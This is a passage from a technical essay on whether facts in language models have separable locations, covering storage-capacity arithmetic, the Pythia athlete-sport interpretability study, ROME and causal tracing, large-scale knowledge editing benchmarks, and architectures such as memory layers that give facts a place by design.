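Allen-Zhu and Li make a similar argument. They note that 2 bits is a quarter of what an 8-bit parameter can hold, and conclude that knowledge must be "very compactly stored inside the model across all layers". Their figure does show that storage is compact, but it doesn't quite show that storage spans all layers. If each parameter can hold up to 8 bits, a quarter of the parameters, such as three layers out of twelve, could in principle hold everything. A more realistic limit is 2.3 bits, the most that any of their models stored per parameter. If that limit also applies to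 each part of a model, almost 90% of the parameters must hold facts. Even then, each fact could be in a single layer.

One objection to the first premise is that real facts follow patterns. In a blog post on how to think about memorization, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorize "children". Facts can also predict each other, which lets a model store them together in less space. But patterns don't make facts easier to locate. If a model uses an Italian-sounding name to guess an Italian birthplace, it uses the same weights for everyone with such a name. Only what the name doesn't predict, such as Florence rather than Rome, is specific to one person, and that information can't be compressed.

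The second premise is uncertain for real models, which may be full, undertrained on rare facts or using their capacity for other things. But little depends on it, because even a model far below its capacity would have to share its neurons among facts, as the arithmetic for neurons will show.

### A full hard disk

A full hard disk holds as much data as it can, yet every file on it has an address. The drive can overwrite one file without changing the others, and finding a file is no harder on a full disk than on a nearly empty one.

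Incompressible facts are particularly easy to store separately, because they share nothing that would make storing them together worthwhile. If it takes 8.2 bits to specify a person's university, giving each person a separate 9-bit slot would waste less than a tenth of the space.

Counting bits doesn't show that facts share weights, either, so we can't tell from density alone whether a single fact has a location. At 2 bits per weight, a 16-bit fact takes up the equivalent of eight weights, and there would be enough weights for every fact to have eight to itself.

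A disk reads only the sector that the computer requests, but a standard MLP layer in a transformer multiplies its input by all of its weights for every token, so the model cannot read eight weights and ignore the rest. Each weight affects the output unless the number it multiplies is zero or its neuron is inactive.

### The cost of a neuron for each fact

The simplest way to give a fact its own weights in an MLP is to give it a neuron that is active for that fact alone. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights, so a fact of 16 bits would use

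16 bits / 8,192 weights ≈ 0.002 bits per weight

This is about a thousandth of the measured 2 bits per parameter. To reach 2 bits, each neuron would have to account for about 1,000 facts. A gated layer would store even fewer bits per parameter, because each of its neurons has 12,288 weights.

With one fact per neuron, the MLP layers of a model of this width with 32 layers and 16,384 neurons in each could store about 524,000 facts, compared with about 540 million at 2 bits per weight. Reserving a neuron for each subject instead of each fact would close little of this gap. If each neuron held ten facts about one subject, such as Marie Curie, the layer would store 0.02 bits per weight, a hundredth of the measured ratio.

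A single matrix with no neurons can give each fact its own column if every input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then stores only 4,096 facts of 12 bits each, or about 0.003 bits per weight.

Given these figures, the second premise matters little. A real model that used only 1% of its capacity for facts and stored them in its MLP layers would hold 0.02 bits per weight, which is still ten facts for every neuron. Garcia and colleagues also reject accounts in which individual neurons store facts, because such storage uses too many parameters.

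So the third premise is right about ordinary MLP layers, but only because of how they use their weights. It also doesn't imply that every weight helps store every fact. A fact might depend on only ten neurons in one layer, though at 2 bits per weight each of those neurons would then help store about 10,000 facts.

A transformer can also read its weights more selectively. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only one expert per layer. It left about nine tenths of its weights unread at each step and still stored about 1.5 bits per parameter. But this selection is coarse, because each expert has room for a great many facts. The tokens of a name may also go to different experts, so the capacity figure doesn't show whether facts about one person are stored together.

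### Three facts in nineteen numbers

The embedding table in every transformer works much like a disk, because the model looks up only the rows for the tokens in the text.

In the largest data set of Basareh and colleagues, each entity's row in the table uses 19 numbers for three facts of about 14 bits each, or about 2.2 bits per number. The rows must hold most of this information, because the rest of the model can hold at most about a fifth of it. The table is therefore about as dense as the models that Allen-Zhu and Li filled with facts, but each number in it may help store as few as three facts, all about the same subject. The third premise fails for such a table. This conclusion is an inference from the number of bits, not the result of an experiment that changed the rows.

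The facts would then be stored in their subject's row, but not necessarily in separate parts of it. The model may use six separate numbers for each fact, or it may spread all three facts over the whole row. Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence of such mixing in models whose vectors were too short. At a length of 48, the models gave nearly equal probability to the correct answer and to the subject's other attributes. When a model was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked about third out of 4,096. With longer vectors, a small change along the right direction usually replaced one attribute and left the subject's others unchanged, so a fact's location in those models was a direction within the row rather than a few of its numbers.

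In the model of Basareh and colleagues, changing an entity's row can affect even facts about other entities, because the model uses the same table for input and output. Each row is also its entity's output code, which the model compares with its final vector whenever it chooses an answer. Correcting a fact about an entity by changing its row therefore also changes that entity's score as a possible answer to every other question. On average, each entity is the answer to three questions, and about 95% of entities are the answer to at least one.

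This problem disappears if the model has separate input and output tables, because a change to an input row then can't affect any prompt that doesn't contain its token. But most names in real text consist of several tokens, and the row for "Marie" is used in every prompt about anyone called Marie. Embedding rows can therefore give facts a location only in models where each subject has its own token, which is mostly not the case in ordinary language models.

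### Shared weights, separate answers

Facts that share weights can still be changed cleanly, contrary to the assumption behind the fourth premise. One example is a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 4), which recalls the capitals of three countries. The inputs are France (1, 0), Italy (0.6, 0.8) and Spain (0.6, −0.8), and the outputs are Paris (1, 0), Rome (0, 1) and Madrid (−0.6, 0.8). As before, the capital with the highest dot product is the answer.

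Suppose somebody wants the matrix to give Rome as the capital of France, with the other answers unchanged. It is enough to change the first column from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

| Input | Vector before | Answer before | Vector after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (0, 1) | Rome |
| Italy | (3, 3.2) | Rome | (2.4, 3.8) | Rome |
| Spain | (−1.8, −3.2) | Madrid | (−2.4, −2.6) | Madrid |

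The two changed weights affect the output for all three countries, because the first number of every input is above zero. The vectors for Italy and Spain change too, but Rome and Madrid still score highest. The two weights therefore meet the definition of a separable location, even though all three facts depend on them.

A different change to the same two weights has the opposite effect. If the first column becomes (3, 0), France keeps Paris, but Italy and Spain also get Paris. So only a particular change to these weights is specific to France, not the weights themselves.

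When a large matrix stores facts as a sum of products, adding one fact changes nearly every weight slightly but hardly changes the scores for other facts. No small set of weights is specific to that fact, yet someone can change the fact with almost no side effects.

A defender of the argument could correctly reply that three countries are too few, and that a nearly full matrix has less room for error. Density matters here because training near the limit leaves the right scores only slightly above the highest wrong ones, so a small disturbance is more likely to change an answer. A single edit still affects only the facts with the smallest margins, but a long series of edits can erase the margins of many others.

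### A claimed proof that clean edits are impossible

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), offers a proof that no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general once a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

The proof concerns a d-by-d matrix that returns a stored vector for each of n inputs, where n is larger than d. An edit is perfectly general, in this sense, if the matrix returns exactly the new vector for the edited input. It is perfectly local if the vectors for all other inputs stay exactly the same. The theorem states that a perfectly general edit changes the other vectors, on average, by at least

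(c / √d) · (1 − d/n) · the size of the intended change

Here c describes how strongly the inputs overlap. In the proof, keeping n − 1 outputs fixed while changing one imposes more conditions than the matrix has degrees of freedom. The basic point is sound, because if the other inputs span all d dimensions, keeping their outputs fixed also fixes the whole matrix, and no edit is possible.

But the premises are much narrower than the claim. A language model doesn't have to return exact vectors, because the right answer only needs the highest score. In the small matrix, which had three inputs in two dimensions, changing France's capital to Rome was perfectly general by Guo's definition. The vectors for Italy and Spain changed, as the theorem predicts, but the model's answers about them didn't.

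Requiring exact vectors also rules out dense storage. A matrix can return freely chosen exact vectors for at most d inputs, or 4,096 in a model of that width. The matrix in the theorem can store more than d vectors exactly only if they satisfy the same linear relations as their inputs. If the right answer only has to score highest, the limit for random vectors is about 630,000.

The proof also needs more than the stated assumption, which only sets a maximum for how much the inputs overlap. Under that assumption, one input could be perpendicular to all the others, and editing its fact would not disturb the others, however many facts the matrix held. The proof excludes this case by relying on the overlaps being random.

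*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) also finds that edits don't interfere with each other if the representations of facts are perpendicular. It treats lossless editing as equivalent to the absence of superposition, but this is true only if any change to another fact's output counts as a loss, even when the answer stays the same.

The word "general" is also misleading. In knowledge editing, it usually means that the model also gives the new answer to reworded versions of the question. The theorem covers only the original question's input vector, and rewording the question may change that vector somewhat.

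Guo uses the theorem to derive a limit of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B, after which the damage to other facts exceeds a chosen threshold. According to the formula, a single edit disturbs the other outputs by about 0.9% of the intended change. Guo tested the limit with ROME, which edits a fact by adding a product of two vectors to an MLP matrix. The model kept 99.1% of 5,000 other facts after one edit, 90.8% after ten and 84.1% after fifteen.

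The match is less convincing than it looks because Guo set the threshold at the point where forgetting became measurable on questions from the same collection. Raising the threshold by half changes the budget to 19 edits, and lowering it by half changes the budget to 6. The calculation also adds up the disturbances as though they all pointed in the same direction, while the proof treats them as independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits, which would give a budget of about 85. The forgetting may well be real, but the theorem doesn't explain why it begins so early.

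### Mixed facts in a model with room to spare

How densely a matrix stores facts doesn't determine whether they share weights. A matrix with a million weights that stores just two random associations as a sum of products uses almost none of its capacity, but it still spreads both associations over all million weights.

Something similar happens to features in trained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and co-authors on models with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had a separate direction. But random starting weights can draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. Lecomte and co-authors established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

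A neuron that responds to many subjects is therefore poor evidence that a model is full, because the mixing may be left over from the random values the model's weights had before training. So a larger model, even with much more room, wouldn't automatically have facts that are easier to separate.

### Finding a fact and explaining its recall

Finding the weights behind a fact wouldn't necessarily explain how the model recalls it. Google DeepMind's team narrowed down the recall of athletes' sports to five MLP layers but couldn't explain how those layers did it. The team's post argues that the recall of some facts may have no explanation of the usual kind.

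Researchers normally try to break a computation into simple steps with meaningful intermediate results. In an image classifier, for example, a neuron might detect a vertical edge, and later neurons might combine edges into shapes. This works because the same edges occur in many images. The post uses "macrofeature" for a property shared by many examples and "microfeature" for a property specific to a single example or a small group of closely related ones.

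In pure memorization, earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Someone who knows that LeBron James plays for the Lakers can't infer from that which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. So no macrofeature available before the lookup can help find the answer, because a feature that did would also help with new examples.

An intermediate result in such a task can be either a macrofeature that doesn't matter, such as "the first name is George", or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. The team found that information of the first kind remains present all the way to the model's output. A neuron that computes an arbitrary mixture might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other numbers for other athletes. One can describe any neuron exactly by listing its output for every athlete, and the network's answer is then a sum of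 such lists. Training produces lists that add up to a high score for the right sport and a low score for the others. This description is accurate, but it amounts to a lookup table and contains no simpler rule.

This limits our ability to explain a stored fact but doesn't rule out locating it. Similarly, someone can find the record for LeBron James on a disk even though no rule explains why it contains "Lakers". The limit follows from the first premise rather than from density, so it would apply even to a nearly empty network that had memorized ten random facts.

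The argument from dense storage applies only to the lookup itself. The post sets aside features that the model derives from the answer, such as "plays basketball", and these may well have a readable location. In the trained models of Ravfogel and colleagues, the lookup takes place in the embedding table. The MLP then selects the requested attribute by a general rule that also works for new facts. Researchers can explain this selection step, even though the table is only a list.

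The team suggests two other approaches. One is to look for structure in how the neurons combine. For example, each neuron might provide weak, independent evidence about the sport, and together this evidence might give a reliable answer. But disproving one such hypothesis leaves many similar ones, and the team doubts that even a correct one would be of much practical use. The other approach is to explain why the model gives an answer, rather than how, by using influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to it.

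Even recalling an athlete's sport isn't pure memorization. A classifier given only the embedding of the last token of an athlete's name predicts the sport better than one given only how common each sport is. Researchers can look for meaningful intermediate steps in the part of recall that relies on hints from the name. For athletes whose sport doesn't fit those hints, the team expects to find only a lookup.

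## Attempts to find, change and separate single facts

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, described an attempt to trace one kind of fact to individual neurons. The team tested whether Pythia 2.8B, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters, could name the sports of athletes in baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example from golf to show what kind of answer to give, and ended with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From a larger Wikidata list, the team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This threshold reduces the number of lucky guesses but doesn't exclude them.

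Athletes are a good test case because one token of a name rarely determines the athlete's sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from that which sport someone called Michael Duncan plays. The model has to combine the two tokens before it can look up the sport.

The team began by removing whatever the task didn't need. An attention head in layer 16 copies the sport from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything from that layer onward with a fixed linear readout calculated from the model's own weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The readout was still correct for about 90% of the athletes when applied as early as layer 6. It also worked nearly as well when the input was only the name, so the model looks up the sport even without a question about it. Attention heads from layer 2 onward mattered little.

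For two-token names, this left five MLP layers (2 to 6). Their input is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The readout applied to their output gets the sport right for 86% of the athletes. So the sport has a readable location, a direction in the vector at the last token of the name. Explaining how roughly 50,000 neurons produce it was harder.

Google DeepMind's team tested two explanations. In the one it called single-step detokenization, each neuron independently recognizes certain full names. For example, a neuron could compute ReLU(first name is Michael + surname is Jordan − 1), which is positive only if both parts match. To save space, the same neuron could also recognize Tim Duncan. It would then respond to Tim Jordan by mistake, but if every athlete had many such neurons, each shared with different people, the mistakes would mostly cancel and the contributions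 to the right sport would add up.

If this were true, the five layers would work independently. But when the team replaced the signal from one layer to another with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2. Later layers therefore build on results from earlier ones.

The same neurons should also affect every fact the model knows about a person, since their role is to recognize the name. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, replaced one neuron's output at a time with its average, and recorded the effect on each answer. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

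Finally, the neurons that feed the readout directly should combine the two names themselves. To test this, the team calculated

excess = response to Michael Jordan − average response to other Michaels − average response to other Jordans + average response to everyone else

This excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up separate contributions from the first name and the surname. For the median athlete, the neurons connected directly to the readout produced only about 23% of the excess that reached the readout, so most of the combining had happened earlier. The team warns that this experiment involved many subjective choices, but all three results support the same conclusion.

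In the other explanation, hash and lookup, early layers scramble the sum of the first-name and last-name vectors, so that Michael Jordan's vector no longer resembles Michael Smith's, and later layers use the result to look up the sport. If the early layers only scrambled, a classifier trained on their output couldn't predict the sport of new athletes better than chance, which was 33%. The classifier was right about 50% of the time on the summed names alone, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't do.

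The early layers do scramble names, though. On a scale where 100% means the MLP's output keeps no trace of the simple sum, most of the five layers scored 60 to 70%, compared with 20 to 40% when the team shuffled the layers' weights. These results fit a mixed version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers scramble names and also store some information about sports. The team found this version extremely hard to disprove.

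One neuron in layer 5 stood out because it usually responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is like lowering the probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron is a causal location for a class of facts, but not for any one player's sport. It also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it isn't specific to baseball.

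After six or seven person-months, the team gave up without narrowing the lookup to particular neurons or a single layer. It doesn't claim to have ruled out an explanation. It advises treating the early layers as a black box that produces one embedding for a multi-token name, and studying how later layers use that embedding. One of the researchers later called the results fairly negative and said they were a reason to try other approaches to interpretability.

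The study covered one relation in one small model, and 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations of the weights could fit the data. The test on Michael Jordan is still informative because, if different neurons matter for his sport and his draft year, someone might be able to change one fact without changing the other, even though the model also uses those neurons for facts about other people.

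### Several contributions to one answer

Copying a stored fact to the end of the prompt also involves more than one component. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied this step in *Summing Up The Facts*, mainly in the same Pythia model. They could estimate how much each head added to the score of each answer, and which token that amount came from, because the heads and MLP layers all add to the residual stream.

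In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. As an invented example, suppose the subject adds 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 points each to Italy and Spain. Italy then has the highest score, with 4 points, whereas the subject alone would leave it tied with Rome and the relation alone would leave it tied with Spain.

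The attention heads that read the subject can supply facts irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still significantly raises the score for "basketball". This is why the model's top-ranked wrong answers include both other facts about the subject and answers that would suit a different subject.

Such sums complicate the search for a causal location. The heads that read "country of" help the model answer "Italy", but they contain nothing about the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the most important heads of this kind with outputs from other prompts, performance didn't fall on average. A head that does carry the fact might also seem unimportant if the other contributions are enough to produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several other models of that period, although early results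 suggested that the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Changing a fact might be possible without understanding every neuron involved. The best-known attempt is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. They used causal tracing to choose where to edit.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* illustrates tracing with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives Seattle a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the tower's name lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original vectors at one token, across a block of neighboring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. Averaged over many facts, the effect of restoring them was largest in fairly early MLP layers, so Meng and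 colleagues edited there.

ROME treats the output matrix of one MLP layer as an associative memory, as Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain in *Factual Association*. The input, or key k, is the list of neuron activations for the subject. The desired output v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, which ROME finds by optimization. It then changes the matrix W to

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C records how strongly other keys use each direction. The vector Λ has to be just large enough for the new matrix to return v, so

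Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

For a different subject with key k′, the output changes by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C⁻¹ reduces this cross-talk by making the edit mostly use directions that few other keys rely on. In the small matrix that stores the capitals of France, Italy and Spain, calculating C from those three inputs gives exactly the edit that made Rome the capital of France without changing the other two answers. In a language model, ROME estimates C from a sample of text, so it protects commonly used directions but doesn't check particular facts.

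If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had recalled correctly. Tracing placed many of them in layers that methods like ROME don't usually edit, such as layers 16 to 20. The paper scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

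At layer 6, the correlation between an edit's success and the tracing result for that layer was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. However, when nearly every edit succeeds, little variation is left for tracing to predict, and the failures in the last layer may account for much of what the choice of layer explains. Edits scored high in layers 6, 13 and 21, and a fact can't be stored only in one layer and also only in another, so a successful edit is not good evidence of where the fact is stored.

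An edit can succeed in any layer because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the unedited model, when asked where the Space Needle is, scores Seattle at 8 and Paris at 1. If an edit in some layer adds 10 to the score for Paris whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle, the model will answer "Paris", even though all the weights that gave Seattle its 8 points may still be in place. The edit only has to respond to a vector that identifies the subject, and many layers contain one.

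*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit can be misleading. The paper studies truthfulness rather than single facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong. An earlier method had used classifiers to pick the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, and the same type of correction worked much worse at random heads, which looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

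The difference almost disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible correction for each set of heads. Both the selected heads and 16 random ones then did about as well as training that could adjust all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and tested one at a time, five each worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The simple correction had worked better on the selected heads because it was calculated from the same activations used to select them.

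A successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact before the edit. A stronger test would compare the edit with the best edits at other locations and check whether removing the supposed location stops the model from giving the old answer.

### Thousands of edits

Even if an edit only outweighs the old fact, it may be good enough for someone who wants to correct a model. But as edits accumulate, models forget previous ones and can get worse at reasoning and at answering other questions, according to earlier studies summarized in *KLOD* (2026). One possible cause is that each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of words it wasn't meant to affect, and these shifts add up.

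How soon this happens depends heavily on the editing method. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method called RoSE scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40. In *HiEdit* (2026), models edited with the baseline methods got sharply worse at most general language tasks after about 5,000 edits, while those edited with HiEdit kept most of their scores close to the original level after 10,000. Methods designed for isolated edits, including ROME, did very badly in the same paper's test with 8,000 edits. These studies use different models and scores, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they vary too much for any one of them to be a general limit. Guo's figure of about 13 edits for Llama-2 applies to ROME rather than to language models in general.

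*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares sequential and batch editing. Sequential editing makes corrections one at a time, each to the already edited weights. Batch editing calculates a single change to the weights that satisfies all the corrections together. Batch editing was still effective with 10,000 facts, while sequential methods did substantially worse. The paper also gives a sequential procedure that produces exactly the same weights as batch editing at every step.

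If one calculation can fit 10,000 corrections into a model, a lack of room can't be the reason that making the same number one after another fails. Dense storage explains why an edit slightly disturbs other facts, but much of the damage comes from calculating edits without accounting for earlier edits and existing knowledge.

Two other studies from 2026 looked for the cause in the weights. A weight matrix amplifies some input directions much more than others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's general abilities are closely associated with the most amplified directions. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and the model's abilities declined along with them. Protecting the directions preserved much more of the model's ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits,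 More Stable* (2026) reports that the longest-lasting sequential methods share one normalization step, and that performance collapsed immediately when it was removed. The step made successive changes nearly perpendicular to each other and limited their size, so they interfered less.

Correcting a fact by further training doesn't require choosing a location in the model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts through stories and questions that required reasoning. Over five batches, performance on earlier batches fell modestly, but scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, didn't fall.

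An editing method may damage other facts even if the model still scores well on general tests after 20,000 edits. These tests average over many questions, so a model could lose thousands of obscure facts without a visible change in its MMLU score. Researchers can check every fact only in a model whose facts are all known.

### Replacing all the facts at once

Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with 16 wordings for each pair, and gave every title and every author its own token. They stored the facts in an MLP that they had trained separately and then frozen. A much smaller component beside it could learn the sentence patterns, and a router mixed the two outputs.

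They then assigned new authors to 328, 819 or 1,638 of the books (2, 5 or 10% of the total). Their own method replaces the old MLP with a new one trained on the complete revised list and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged. For comparison, they edited the old MLP with three established methods. ROME makes one change per fact, while MEMIT calculates a joint change for many facts. AlphaEdit also calculates a joint change, but restricts it to directions that the facts to be preserved hardly use.

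The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on the changed facts, on new wordings of them, and on the facts that should have stayed the same, so it is low if any of the three is low. The last column is the ratio of the model's perplexity after the edit to its perplexity before, measured on words other than the authors' names. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts words, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

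| Method | Score, 328 edits | Score, 819 edits | Score, 1,638 edits | Perplexity ratio on other words, 1,638 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New MLP | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

The methods scored low for different reasons. After 328 edits, ROME had changed every chosen fact correctly, but the model got less than 1% of the other facts right. With 1,638 edits, MEMIT preserved 99.5% of the other facts but made almost none of the intended changes. AlphaEdit was in between, getting 48% of the chosen facts and 77% of the others right. Replacing the MLP raised perplexity on other words by at most 6%, slightly more than AlphaEdit and MEMIT did.

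Lack of capacity can't explain these failures, because a new MLP of the same size held the whole revised list. The old MLP also wasn't especially full by the standards of Allen-Zhu and Li. It had about 393,000 weights, or 24 per fact, so at 14 bits per fact it stored just under 0.6 bits per weight. But the matrix that the other methods changed receives only 512 numbers from the neurons, while the model had to preserve more than 14,000 facts. That many facts probably use every available direction to some extent, and even AlphaEdit can't find directions that leave all of them undisturbed.

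Facts may be easier to change in an MLP with more neurons. In a second version, Garcia and colleagues doubled the number of neurons and calculated the MLP's weights instead of training them. The best of the older methods scored 0.847 with 10% of the facts changed, compared with 0.550 in the first version. Since the way the facts were stored also changed, we can't attribute the improvement to the extra neurons alone.

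The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Replacing the MLP requires a complete list of the facts it should contain, and no such list exists for an ordinary language model. ROME was also never intended for hundreds of successive edits. The experiment shows that the facts as a collection can have a separable location, even when nobody can separate one fact from the others.

### Giving facts a place by design

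That separation resulted from restrictions that forced the transformer to rely on its MLP for the facts, and these restrictions reduce how many facts it can store. In a related experiment by Garcia and colleagues, transformers that only had to answer from the facts they had trained on stored about two to eight times as many facts as transformers with the same number of parameters that had to work with any replacement MLP. This was apparently because attention helped to store the facts. The factor is approximate because the two tests used slightly different standards of accuracy.

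Memory layers divide a model's storage more finely, into table entries. A memory layer compares the current vector with a large table of trained keys and adds the values belonging to the few best matches. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges and co-authors at Meta tested tables with up to 128 billion parameters and found the largest gains on factual questions. Entries that the layer doesn't select have no effect on its output, whereas a standard MLP uses all its weights for every token. But training determines what each entry contains, so a fact may be spread over several entries, and each of those may also serve other facts. The table mainly increases memory use rather than computation, since the model reads only a few entries for each token.

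Cheng and co-authors (2026) placed lookup embeddings inside the layers of a mixture-of-experts model. Their system, Engram, uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a large table, and a gate adjusts how much of the result enters the residual stream. The phrase "Michael Jordan" therefore has its own rows, unlike in an ordinary embedding table, although another phrase can sometimes share a row with it.

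When Cheng and co-authors switched the tables off in a trained model, it lost much more of its ability to answer factual questions than of its reading comprehension, so a large part of its factual recall depended on the tables. The tables are organized by short phrases, which often coincide with subjects, but the experiment switched everything off at once, so it didn't test whether changing one row would change only that subject's facts. With the total number of parameters fixed, dividing them between the tables and the experts worked better than giving them all to either one.

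A different approach separates text by document. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan set aside some MLP neurons for memorization and switched on the same subset of them each time a given document appeared in training. The remaining neurons were active for every document. Training on other documents keeps changing the shared neurons but mostly leaves a document's own subset unchanged, so wording that occurs only in that document tends to be stored there. Switching off the reserved neurons after training can suppress the memorized text while keeping most of the model's general ability.

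This method works for a passage that appears many times in training and that the model might recite. It is less suited to a fact such as a capital city, which appears in thousands of different documents. The shared neurons are active for all of those documents, so they are likely to learn the fact. The method also needs to recognize repeated copies of a document during training and to reserve neurons that are inactive most of the time.

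In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and co-authors (2025) looked for a similar division in already trained models. They measured curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over all text, curvature is high for directions that the model uses for many kinds of text. It is low for directions that matter only for a particular memorized passage, though these may have high curvature on that passage.

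Researchers removed the directions with low average curvature from some of the weight matrices. The models then recited much less memorized text, even from passages the researchers hadn't targeted. They largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a text in the prompt, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without such a text. Factual recall therefore seems to rely more than reasoning does on directions with specialized uses. The method can weaken factual recall in general, but it doesn't identify which direction to change for a single fact, such as the capital of France.
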